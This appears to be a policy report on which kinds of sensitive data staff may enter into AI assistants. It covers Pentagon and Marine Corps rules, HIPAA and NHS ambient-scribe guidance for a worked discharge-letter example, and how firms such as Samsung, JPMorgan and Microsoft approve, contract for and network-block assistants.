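The platform also did less than a commercial assistant can. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an official's complaint in September 2026 that GenAI.mil had no programming interface, couldn't work inside an email inbox and didn't let the official build agents (assistants that carry out tasks by themselves). The lack of inbox access did avoid one of the riskier connections. The complaint about agents is odd, since the department had claimed in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. The department may have been counting simple custom chatbots, or some users may have had functions that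 others lacked.

### How the Marine Corps moved the line

Impact Levels change slowly, but the list of data that staff may enter at a given level can change within a year, as in the Marine Corps.

The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, signed on 21 January 2026, opened GenAI.mil to all Marines, civilian staff and contractors using government equipment. They could enter controlled unclassified information, but not personally identifiable information, protected health information or classified information. ExecutiveGov reported that the Navy set the same limits on personal and health data.

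An assistant can allow CUI and forbid personal data, even though much personal data is itself CUI, because an Impact Level is mainly a finding about security and privacy can require a separate check. DISA says that at IL4 some types of CUI may need an additional assessment before a service can host them, "e.g., for privacy".

By late November, staff could enter more kinds of sensitive data. Semper Admin's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a page in an online guide for Marine administrators, says that they may now enter CUI and 36 categories of PII. These include Social Security numbers, disability information, financial information and "Medical Information". Staff still may not enter PHI or classified data, and they may submit only the personal data that the task requires.

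The list also includes names, ranks and work email addresses. If the January ban covered the same categories, it ruled out an ordinary email signature. Troops had told DefenseScoop in December that people were trying GenAI.mil on awards packages and performance reviews, which are about specific people. Users could have replaced the names with placeholders, but it's unlikely that all of them did. The November list probably brought the rule closer to what people were already doing.

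Suppose a clerk wants to use GenAI.mil to update a duty roster because a corporal has the flu. Whether the clerk may do so depends on how the note reporting the illness is worded and where it came from.

| What the clerk enters | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "One Marine is unavailable until Thursday" | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Corporal Reyes is unavailable until Thursday" | Barred | Allowed |
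| Reyes's own email, which mentions the flu | Barred | Probably allowed, if the task needs the diagnosis |
| The clinic's form, with the same diagnosis | Barred | Barred as a medical record |

The January rule is crude but easy to apply, because the clerk only has to notice that the note identifies someone. The November rule is more useful, but the clerk must distinguish "Medical Information" from PHI, and a sentence about someone's flu might be either.

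Legally, the difference depends largely on who holds the information. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers identifiable health information held by care providers, insurers and their contractors, but excludes employment records. The clinic's copy of the form is therefore PHI, while a copy in the unit's personnel file may not be. Semper Admin gives the clerk a simpler instruction: keep medical records, mental health information and other healthcare data out altogether. That instruction covers the clinic's form, but it is less clear whether it covers an email in which Reyes mentions seeing a therapist.

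The requirement to submit only what the task needs is more helpful here than either definition. A roster needs only a name and a date, so the clerk can delete the mention of flu without having to decide which definition applies.

The evidence for the November rule is second-hand. Semper Admin cites a data-handling authorisation that its subject expert provided on 29 November 2026, and says that this overrides the January message. But another page on the same site still tells Marines not to enter PII. A clerk who reads only that page will withhold data that the platform may accept, though this is safer than entering PII without authorisation.

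### Commercial models on the classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on IL6 and IL7 networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". (SpaceX now owns xAI, which makes Grok.) The list mixes companies that make models with companies that mostly supply the computers to run them, so troops will not necessarily have eight assistants to choose from.

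An agreement does not mean that an assistant is already in use. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already under contract and others were still finalising the details. The department did not say when the models would arrive on the networks or what, if anything, it was paying.

In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of the department's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other suppliers'. That included all the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both. Claude had run on classified networks as part of Maven, so its replacements presumably do too. But Michael had a strong incentive to say the switch had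 gone well, and Vincent reports no independent comparison of the models.

Access also depends on the supplier's standing with the government. The US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld one of two such designations in September 2026.

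Much else about the classified tier is not public. The announcement does not show which models run at IL6, at IL7 or at neither. In a letter to Hegseth dated 6 July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren requested the full contract terms and asked whether they were the same for all eight companies. Warren (2026) also asked how the department chooses a model for each use, how it compares the accuracy of different models, and why it had picked Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

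The department has since become less open. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website names only two officials. In November, spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven programme.

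Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an adversary would like to know which model helps plan an operation. It's harder to see why the rules on permitted uses have to be secret when the department publishes its rules on permitted data.

### Australia and Britain

Allied governments' published rules don't cover classification levels as high. Australia's protective security framework covers its Department of Defence as well as civilian departments, so the civilian rules are generally the starting point for Defence too. The highest level those rules reach, in the Finance Department, is PROTECTED, the lowest of Australia's classified levels.

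For less sensitive information, Australia is in one respect stricter than the Pentagon. It keeps OFFICIAL: Sensitive information out of public assistants, whereas the Pentagon allows information that would do similarly limited damage if disclosed, as long as it isn't CUI, on IL2 infrastructure that members of the public may share. However, an IL2 service still needs a federal security authorisation that an ordinary consumer account would not have, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

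In Britain, Defra's ban on SECRET data applies to civil servants, not the armed forces. The contrast with the US is still large, because the Pentagon allows secret data in certain copies of the assistant.

### What a separate network cannot stop

A network boundary keeps secret data from people who have no access to the secret network, but it doesn't restrict which of that data people with access can see.

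At IL6, DISA requires only virtual separation between missions, meaning that software keeps them apart on shared machines. Permissions determine whether an analyst working on one region can read another region's files, just as they would in an ordinary company. An assistant that searches with too much access would violate need-to-know even if no data left SIPRNet. On NIPRGPT, the Air Force checked each user's attributes before granting access and logged what users did, and a secret network needs such controls just as much.

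The impact level also doesn't restrict what people do with an answer. When ChatGPT Mil and Grok arrived, NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* asked whether staff could use them for intelligence analysis, targeting or decisions about the use of force. A Pentagon official replied that the tools were certified for CUI at IL5. This didn't answer the question, because unclassified data can contribute to a bad targeting decision and IL5 certification doesn't forbid that use. OpenAI has agreed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons with the Pentagon, but the announcement did not say whether they apply to ChatGPT Mil. Officials from both organisations told Nextgov that they did not want models on GenAI.mil used for combat, which is reassuring but isn't a published rule.

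An awkward problem is that harmless items can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose three unclassified emails mention a ship's fuel delivery, a cancelled training course and an order for arctic clothing. Together they may show roughly when the ship sails and where it is going. The military calls this *classification by compilation*.

Giving the combination the highest label of its parts, as Metere does, is not enough here. For two documents $A$ and $B$, compilation means that

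$$f_2(A \cup B) > \max\{f_2(A),\, f_2(B)\},$$

where $f_2$ is the classification that the material ought to have. Both documents can have correct labels and be on the correct network, and the combination is still in the wrong place. The network can't catch this, because no secret has crossed from the high side to the low side. Someone has created a new one on the low side.

People could always piece together sensitive information from a stack of papers, but an assistant makes this much quicker, and the user may do it unintentionally. GenAI.mil accepts uploaded files, keeps chat histories and has a "deep research" function, so a request to summarise the week's logistics emails could produce such a compilation. The stored chats are a compilation too, and a spy who obtained a large share of them would learn far more than any single user had typed.

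The Department of the Air Force told NIPRGPT's users to "carefully consider the cumulative effect" of the data they entered. This is sensible advice, but like the Energy Department's rule on aggregated prompts, it leaves users to decide what is safe to enter, a decision the separate networks were supposed to make for them. Judging the cumulative effect is also harder than judging whether a document is secret, because the user has to know what an adversary already has.

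DISA wants the department to hold the encryption keys for its stored data. If somebody notices a spill, the department can then destroy the key without the supplier's help, making the spilled data unreadable. This works well only if each key protects a small amount of data. Otherwise, destroying the key for one summary that contains spilled data could also wipe out a month of legitimate work. Destroying the key can't undo the disclosure to anyone who has already read the summary.

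The department now hopes that AI will improve classification labels. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reported that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of ACME, an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information, in October 2026. The Air Force had described the present process as slow and prone to errors and over-classification. Better labels would help match assistants to data, since over-classified material stays on networks where fewer people can work with it, while the wrong assistants can access material whose label is too low.

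But the compilation problem remains even when each document is labelled correctly, and faster declassification could make it worse. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said adversaries might be able to piece together sensitive information from data that the military had declassified bit by bit. To prevent that, ACME would have to compare each document with everything already released, which is a much larger task than assessing the document alone.

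## What may hospital staff do with patient data in an AI assistant?

A surgeon's notes have to reach the family doctor, the pharmacist and often an insurer, so a hospital can't keep patient data on a sealed network, as the Pentagon does with classified data. Health privacy rules therefore depend less on where the data is stored than on who receives it and why.

In the United States, hospital staff may put patient data into an assistant if its provider has signed a particular kind of contract with the hospital. In England, the health service also has rules about the tool and who checks what it writes.

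Suppose a doctor wants an assistant to draft a discharge letter, which tells the family doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. The fictional patient, Ruth Adler, is the 67-year-old former president of the state university. She broke her hip, had surgery, and is going home with a changed dose of a blood thinner.

### What counts as patient data

The US health privacy law HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act) applies to health plans, clearinghouses that process billing data, and healthcare providers that send health information electronically in transactions such as insurance claims. These providers include almost every hospital.

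HIPAA covers *protected health information* (PHI). Under eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*, part of the government's online code of regulations, PHI is information that relates to someone's past, present or future health, care or payment for care. It must also identify the person, or there must be a reasonable basis to believe that someone could use it to do so. The format doesn't matter, so a typed prompt can be PHI. The definition excludes employment records, which complicates the Marine Corps' rule on medical information.

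A *disclosure* is any release or transfer of information outside the organisation that holds it, including giving an outsider access to it. A doctor who sends PHI to an outside company's assistant has therefore disclosed it, even if no human at the company reads the prompt.

### The contract with the provider

A company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on a hospital's behalf is a *business associate*. The hospital must have a *business associate agreement* with it. The American Medical Association (AMA) warns doctors that keeping electronic PHI with a cloud provider without such an agreement violates HIPAA.

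According to the law firm Hunton, when the business associate is a cloud company, the agreement must set out how the company may use and disclose the PHI. It must also require the company to protect the PHI to HIPAA's security standards and report security incidents to the hospital.

Subcontractors that handle PHI for a business associate are business associates too. The firm that sells a hospital its AI assistant often runs it on another company's model. If that company receives prompts containing PHI, the hospital's agreement with the seller isn't enough, and the seller also needs an agreement with the model company.

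A business associate agreement doesn't cover everything a hospital might care about. The AMA suggests using a separate service contract to limit data retention and require the return of data when the service ends. An AI provider could sign a valid business associate agreement and still keep prompts for 30 days. The agreement's required terms also don't address whether the assistant writes accurate letters.

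The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed stricter security rules in January 2025. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* explains that hospitals would have to revise their agreements with business associates and, at least once a year, obtain written verification of the associates' safeguards. According to CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026), hospitals would also need a written inventory of their AI software, which would help them find assistants whose contracts they need to check. These rules are still only proposals, and HHS has moved the target date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027.

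### How much the assistant may see

Even with an agreement in place, the *minimum necessary* rule restricts what staff may send the provider. Hospitals must take reasonable steps to limit the PHI they use, disclose or request to what the purpose requires.

For use inside the hospital, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* requires the hospital to identify which people, or classes of people, need PHI for their work. The hospital must also decide which categories of PHI they need and on what conditions, and make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. These rules, which date from 2000, are close to role-based access control.

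According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, the rule doesn't apply when a healthcare provider requests or receives patient data for treatment. So the hospital can send Adler's family doctor the full discharge letter without having to justify each line.

Treating Adler does not necessarily entitle a doctor to give an assistant the whole chart, because an AI company is not a healthcare provider. Read literally, the exception covers sending the finished letter to the family doctor but not sending the prompt to the AI company.

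HHS says that hospitals may let doctors and nurses see entire records as needed, but the hospital's policy must say so explicitly and include a justification. A hospital that connects an assistant to its records should therefore decide which parts the assistant may fetch for a discharge letter. If the assistant may fetch the entire record, the hospital should write down why. It can set this out once, in a standard protocol for routine letters, so nobody has to review each prompt.

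On 19 November 2026, HHS published final changes to the Privacy Rule, the part of the HIPAA regulations that contains the minimum necessary standard, but the changes are to other parts of the rule. They take effect on 19 January 2027, with compliance required by 19 July 2027, according to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*. The main change gives hospitals 15 days instead of 30 to answer patients' requests for their own records. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, reports that the head of HHS's privacy office also expects the changes to improve data sharing and care coordination.

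In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) pointed to a potential new exception to HIPAA's minimum necessary standard that could affect assistants. It would cover care coordination involving health plans, so hospitals that share data with insurers will want to check whether the final text includes it. The exception would make little difference to Adler's letter, which is already exempt because it goes to a doctor for treatment.

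### Why removing the name is not enough

HIPAA's limits don't apply to information that no longer identifies anyone. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* notes that a company holding only properly de-identified data is not a business associate. If the doctor could de-identify Adler's notes, putting them into a public assistant would be legal under HIPAA.

The regulation allows two ways to de-identify patient data. Under *expert determination*, someone with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", and documents the analysis. Under *Safe Harbor*, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

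Safe Harbor requires removing other identifiers as well as names. The table shows how it applies to Adler's notes, using examples from HHS guidance on de-identification.

| In the notes | May it stay? |
|---|---|
| "Ruth Adler" | No |
| "R.A." | No, because initials are part of a name |
| "67 years old" | Yes. Only ages above 89 have to go into a single "90 or older" group |
| "Admitted 3 November 2026" | Only the year |
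| "Blood test on 5 November" | Only the year |
| "Lives in Springfield" | No, because it is smaller than a state |
| "Former president of the state university" | No |
| "Surgeon: Dr Patel" | Usually, since the list doesn't include the names of hospital staff |
| "Broken hip, takes a blood thinner" | Yes, unless the hospital knows that it points to her |

The example of the former president comes from HHS. The list of identifiers doesn't name job titles, but this one would identify the patient when combined with almost anything else, and any hospital would have to know that. HHS gives a similar example of a patient who makes the news by having an unusually large number of babies at once. A doctor who removed every date and address from that patient's record would still not have de-identified it.

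Ordinary details can identify people too. HHS cites an estimate that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents. The figure falls to about 0.04 percent with only the year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code.

One way to express this is *k-anonymity*, which requires that at least $k$ people match the details in a record that a recipient could use to look someone up. Almost certainly only one person matches "a former president of the state university, aged 67". In a state of several million people, many more match "a woman of 67 who broke her hip this year". HHS doesn't set a required value of $k$, because the right one depends on what the recipient can find out.

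If a doctor uses a personal account, the AI company may hold the doctor's name, the network address and the time of the prompt. From these it could work out roughly which hospital the patient was in and when, even if the doctor deleted the hospital and date from the text. An expert would have to take this into account. In practice, a hospital won't hire a statistician to assess one discharge letter, but it could ask one to assess a redaction tool that staff use every day.

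Free text makes redaction harder. HHS requires hospitals to remove recognisable identifiers wherever they appear, including within a narrative. But it isn't always clear what a phrase means. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. A recording of Adler's voice would be harder still to redact, because voice prints are on the list of identifiers.

The regulation also provides for a *limited data set*, which may keep dates, towns and ZIP codes but is still PHI. Hospitals may share it only for research, public health or their own operations, and the recipient must sign a separate agreement. A doctor therefore cannot rely on this provision to enter a discharge letter into an AI assistant through a free account.

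### England's rules for tools that listen

England's most detailed guidance covers *ambient scribes* (also called ambient voice technology), assistants that listen to a consultation, transcribe it and draft a note or letter. NHS England, which oversees the country's health service, regulates their use through guidance, and hospitals and family practices buy them.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* sets out the data rules. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reported it as new on 2 April 2026. Staff should use only products that their organisation has approved. They must tell patients at the start of a session that a scribe is listening, but they don't need explicit consent, because implied consent covers tools that help with a patient's own care. If the patient says no, staff can't use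 the scribe.

The user has to check every output and correct any errors before they enter the record. The hospital may then delete the recording and the transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but it also removes the best evidence of what the patient said. If someone finds a mistake six months later, the hospital may have only the faulty summary.

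These rules followed a warning from NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, who wrote on 9 June 2025 that some products were "still being widely used in clinical practice" despite not complying with NHS England's standards. Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals* quotes the letter, which gives no figure for how widely they were used. According to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025), NHS England added that liability for such products would fall on the hospital trust, the practice or the individual clinician. Doctors therefore have a personal reason to ask whether their employer has approved an app.

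The 2025 rules had teeth on paper. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), a summary from a local committee of family doctors, lists them:

- The product had to meet NHS standards.
- It needed Class I status as a medical device, the lowest-risk class.
- The practice had to complete a clinical safety assessment and a data protection assessment before using it.

The device requirement lasted until 29 July 2026, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, its guidance on which scribes are medical devices. Under this guidance, a scribe is a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments or orders tests by itself, but not if it only transcribes, summarises or drafts for a clinician to review.

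A manufacturer's claims about an AI scribe can determine whether it is a medical device. The MHRA describes two scribes with identical functions, which only summarise conversations. The one whose maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is a medical device, and the other isn't. Medical device status is therefore a poor guide to a scribe's accuracy.

The Royal College of Physicians objected that AI scribes interpret and prioritise what people say as well as transcribing it. Other critics, quoted in BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, said the change relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products, which they have not been trained to do.

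The critics are right that summarising involves clinical judgement. Leaving chest pain out of a summary because the patient mentioned it only in passing is a medical decision of a sort. But Class I status was a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because UK rules require certification by an outside body only from Class IIa upwards. The loss of oversight after the sale may matter more, because makers of medical devices have a legal duty to monitor their products and report serious incidents to the MHRA, and makers of scribes that aren't classed as medical devices don't.

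Suppliers on NHS England's register certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, leaves most of the real testing to the organisations that buy the products. These organisations are supposed to audit the notes, review incidents and collect their own performance data, separate from the manufacturer's. A large teaching hospital can probably do this, but a practice with four doctors seems less likely to manage it.

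The rules also differ within the United Kingdom. The MHRA's guidance applies in England, Wales and Scotland, but Northern Ireland follows the European Union's device regulations, which classify devices differently. A hospital in Belfast therefore can't assume that a scribe is exempt just because a hospital in Liverpool may treat it as exempt. NHS England's guidance and register cover only England.

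### Three ways to draft the letter

The doctor could draft Adler's letter with a public assistant, the hospital's own chatbot, or an assistant built into the record system. The last row of the table applies to a tool that also listens to consultations, because the English guidance is about scribes.

| Rule | Public assistant, name removed | Hospital's chatbot | Assistant in the record system |
|---|---|---|---|
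| Business associate agreement (US) | Broken, because the text is still PHI | Met, if the agreement covers the chatbot | Met, if the agreement covers the assistant |
| Minimum necessary (US) | Can't make up for the missing agreement | Depends on what the doctor pastes | Depends on what the assistant fetches |
| Approval and integration (England) | Broken | Approved, but not integrated | Met, if the hospital has approved it |

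The doctor deletes the name "Ruth Adler" from the notes and pastes the rest into a public assistant. The notes still contain her admission date, her town and her former job, so the doctor has disclosed PHI to a company that has no agreement with the hospital. Turning off chat history or model training doesn't prevent the disclosure, because those settings only affect what happens to the data afterwards.

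A more careful doctor could remove everything that Safe Harbor requires. HIPAA would then allow the prompt, though the hospital's own policy might still forbid it. But a discharge letter needs dates, because the family doctor has to know when the surgery was and when the next blood test is due. The hospital doctor must put the dates back by hand, which may take most of the time the assistant saved, and could easily put one in the wrong place.

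In the hospital's chatbot, the doctor can paste the real notes, including the name and dates. The minimum necessary rule still applies, so a psychiatric consultation from 2009 should stay out unless the letter needs it. The doctor is well placed to make that choice but may be tempted to skip it when busy, because copying the whole chart is quicker than selecting from it.

Copying also creates a safety problem. If the doctor has two patients' records open, Adler's letter may list another patient's blood thinner. NHS England cites this kind of error as a reason to connect scribes directly to the record system, and calls integration "an essential requirement". A chatbot in a separate window can therefore satisfy US privacy law but not meet English guidance.

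When the assistant is built into the record system, the doctor opens Adler's record and asks for a draft. The assistant fetches the notes, so the doctor doesn't have to copy them, and it can place the draft in the right patient's file. But the hospital must control what the assistant fetches. If it can read records that the doctor may not open, it breaks the limits the hospital set for the doctor's role.

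The MHRA's guidance covers almost exactly this use. A scribe that drafts a discharge letter from the patient record, for a clinician to review and edit, is not a medical device as long as it isn't meant to recommend anything new. It becomes one if it gains a function that proposes a different dose of blood thinner. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to hospital leaders, NHS England and the MHRA say they expect scribes to take on more advanced tasks, such as ordering medicines. They tell hospitals to review changes in function that could alter a product's legal status. A hospital may therefore need to reassess a scribe it has already approved when the product is updated.

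### When the letter is late or wrong

Refusing to let staff use an assistant makes work slower and less convenient in most of the organisations considered so far, but in a hospital it can also harm patients. If Adler's letter arrives a week late, her family doctor may renew the old dose of blood thinner. HHS recognises the general problem and says it will monitor the minimum necessary rule so that the rule "does not hinder timely access to quality health care". The exception for treatment serves the same purpose.

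An error in the letter can do more harm than a delay. If the assistant writes "5 mg" where the notes have "2.5 mg" and nobody notices, Adler could bleed to death. If the doctor instead used a public assistant and it drafted the letter correctly, a company would hold a description of Adler's broken hip, which it might delete within weeks without anyone reading it. That would violate HIPAA, while the dosing error could happen in full compliance with every privacy rule described above.

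Disclosure is sometimes the greater harm. If the notes mentioned an HIV test or a violent husband, the patient could lose her job or be in danger after a leak, and the hospital could not undo it. But the doctor can't tell which risk is greater from the sensitivity of the data alone, because even a record with nothing sensitive in it can lead to a fatal dosing error.

Data tiers deal only with disclosure. When a hospital approves an assistant for PHI, it has decided that the provider may hold the data, but staff might easily take the approval as a sign that the assistant is also good at medicine. Protecting privacy can even make the assistant less accurate. Removing dates and history from a prompt protects Adler's privacy, but the assistant needs some of those facts to get the letter right.

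The English rules rely mainly on the clinician's review to ensure accuracy. NHS England warns that an AI scribe may record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis, leave things out, or perform poorly with some accents and speech disorders. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Doctors who gain the most from a quick draft also have the least time to check it. Omissions are particularly hard to catch because the clinician has to remember what the note left out.

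The line between drafting and advising can discourage useful warnings. Suppose Adler's notes show that she takes an over-the-counter painkiller that is dangerous with her blood thinner. An assistant that pointed this out and suggested stopping the painkiller could prevent a bleed, but its maker would then have to meet the rules for medical devices. A maker that wants to avoid those rules has a reason to leave such warnings out, so the assistant that is easiest to approve may omit a danger that is plain from the notes. There is still good reason to test software before it gives medical advice, since bad warnings also do harm.

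Hospitals also need a way to work without the assistant. NHS England tells them to make sure staff are ready to write their own summaries when a patient objects to an AI scribe, and it lists system failure among the technical risks. Without a fallback, a ward that depends on one approved tool could send every letter late on the day the tool goes down.

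## How do firms set tiers and block what falls outside them?

Most firms have no law like HIPAA governing their own secrets, so they can decide which assistants may receive them and can change that decision quickly. Several large firms banned public assistants in 2023. They have since moved to approved assistants, which they buy under business contracts or build on other companies' models, and they use software to block the rest.

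### From bans to approved assistants

Samsung Electronics banned ChatGPT and similar programs in May 2023, about a month after an engineer reportedly uploaded sensitive information to one. Samsung described the ban as temporary, and staff who broke the rules risked dismissal, according to Fortune (2023). The company encouraged staff to use its own AI platform, Gauss, instead.

The "temporary" restriction lasted about three years in Samsung's phone and appliance division. In April and May 2026, 2,500 employees tried out Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House*. Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* that the division opened all three to its staff on 12 June. Gauss remains in use because it connects to Samsung's internal systems.

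The chip division had no date at that point. On 21 June, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Enterprise and its coding agent, Codex, for every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea (*Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees*, 2026). By August, the chip unit System LSI was using Anthropic's coding agent, according to Shaik's *Samsung’s chip division is using Claude AI to speed up development* (2026).

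These announcements name products and divisions but not kinds of data. In May, Samsung was writing rules for different job roles, but an outsider can't tell whether an engineer may now paste an unreleased chip design into Claude.

JPMorgan Chase also restricted ChatGPT early on. About eighteen months later it gave staff LLM Suite, its own assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, according to OODA Loop's *Why companies including JPMorgan and Walmart are opting for internal gen AI*. Fortune (2024) reported that some 50,000 of the bank's 240,000 employees had access in July 2024. FStech's *JPMorgan launches in-house AI chatbot as research analyst* reports that employees still could not use outside chatbots at the time, a rule meant to keep client data on secure servers. By May 2025, LLM Suite had 200,000 users.

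JPMorgan's LLM Suite is a portal where staff choose among interchangeable models that the bank has tested and approved, so the bank can easily withdraw one model from one group. In June 2026 it removed Claude for its Hong Kong staff only, according to American Banker's *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*. Goldman Sachs had done the same in April. FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models* quotes a source who pointed to Anthropic's terms, which forbid use in Greater China. JPMorgan declined to comment.

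JPMorgan is stricter about software that takes actions. Its LLM Suite now supports 1,000 business applications, but the bank prohibits outside agents from operating in its systems, according to Holland (2026) in *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs underscore security in AI plans*.

On 10 June 2026, Microsoft barred its employees from using Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule. Its subsidiary GitHub (2026) had begun offering the model to customers the day before. Microsoft worried that if Anthropic's safety systems flagged a conversation, staff at Anthropic, a competitor, might read Microsoft's secrets, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that employees could still use Microsoft's own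 tools and other partners' models. They could not use DeepSeek, which Microsoft had already ruled out over concerns about data security and Chinese propaganda, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*.

The ban hardly mattered at first, because Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone within days to comply with a US export order. But the retention term remained in August. In September, Anthropic added an option to store records in the customer's own cloud, which would meet at least part of Microsoft's objection.

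### What an enterprise contract buys

Some terms of an enterprise contract are settings that the customer can test. Others the customer has to take on trust.

Firms have no sure way to check that an AI provider keeps its promise not to train on their data. JPMorgan forbids third parties to train models on its data, and Derek Waldron, its chief analytics officer, told American Banker in *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI* that the bank had "all the necessary assurances" about where data goes. But customers can't search a provider's training data. A firm could plant an invented phrase in its prompts and later ask new models about it, but a model that fails to reproduce the phrase may still have been trained on the prompts.

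A firm can partly check how long a vendor keeps its data. If it sets ChatGPT Enterprise to delete old chats, it can see whether they disappear from its employees' accounts, but not whether OpenAI has deleted every other copy.

The details also vary within one contract. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains how the 30-day rule for its most capable models works for customers who otherwise have zero data retention. Customers who buy directly from Anthropic turn retention on separately for each workspace. A bank could therefore keep client data in a workspace with no retention and older models, and open a second workspace for Fable with less sensitive work. (On Microsoft's cloud, this takes a separate subscription.)

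By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers may read it if, for example, the safety systems flag it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Flagged text can be kept longer than 30 days. Eligible customers can get access logs and hold the encryption keys themselves. The logs are useful, but Anthropic produces them, so customers have to trust it for their accuracy. Holding the keys gives customers more control, because a firm can withdraw its key and see whether its stored chats become unreadable.

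Location terms are easy to misread. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* distinguishes the region where OpenAI stores data from the region where the model processes it. On the cheaper Business plan, the customer's choice of region covers only storage. OpenAI keeps safety and abuse-monitoring data in the United States whichever region the customer chooses, according to its *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*. This plan therefore can't keep all of a firm's data out of the US. Since January 2026, eligible Enterprise customers have also been able to choose processing in the US or Europe, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). Customers can confirm which region they selected, but they can't observe where the processing happens.

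A firm is best able to check access by its own staff. OpenAI lets enterprise customers use their own sign-on system and choose which internal sources to connect, so a firm can compare the list of users and connected sources with those it meant to allow.

### What the firm's own software can catch

A contract protects only the data sent to the provider that signed it. Firms use controls on their networks and laptops to keep data away from other providers.

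Suppose the sales manager at the invented firm opens a chatbot on a work laptop to summarise a customer contract. The firm's network filter blocks the connection if the site's address is on a list. Blocking by address is cheap, and 90 percent of organisations block at least some AI apps, according to Netskope, a company that sells such controls. But the filter can't tell whether someone is submitting a customer contract or asking for a recipe.

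If the firm allows the site, the sales manager can log in with a company account or a personal one. The firm decides who gets a company account and can close it when someone leaves. But both kinds of account use the same web address, so the filter can't distinguish between them.

To tell them apart, the firm needs the provider's help. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* sets out the steps:

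1. The firm's proxy, a server that relays web traffic, decrypts the request.
2. It adds a line that lists the organisations whose accounts the firm allows.
3. Anthropic compares the account with the list.
4. If the account belongs to any other organisation, Anthropic refuses the request and tells the user to contact the IT administrator.

ChatGPT has a similar control, which removes personal workspaces from the user's choices. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* tells firms to separately block use without an account, and to configure managed devices so that the desktop and mobile apps work with the proxy. Perimeter 81, a network security service, lists equivalents for Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and GitHub. If a provider offers no such control, the firm can only allow or block the whole site.

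Once the proxy has decrypted the traffic, DLP software can inspect the prompt too. It can also read anything private that staff type, which reduces their privacy. The simplest method looks for patterns. A payment card number, for example, ends in a check digit that depends on the other digits, so software can reject about nine in ten random numbers of the right length. Other methods compare the text with a list of client names or with passages from known confidential documents, or use a trained model to detect text that resembles source code.

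When the software finds a match, it can record the match, warn the user or stop the prompt. A warning leaves the decision to the sales manager, who may know that the customer has already published the contract. ChatGPT Enterprise can show staff their employer's AI policy every 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*, but a general reminder like this is weaker than a warning because it isn't tied to what they are about to type.

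A firm can also block uploads altogether. This prevents some of the worst single mistakes, such as sending a spreadsheet of 40,000 customers, without the firm having to judge what each file contains. But it also stops a sales manager from uploading a public brochure.

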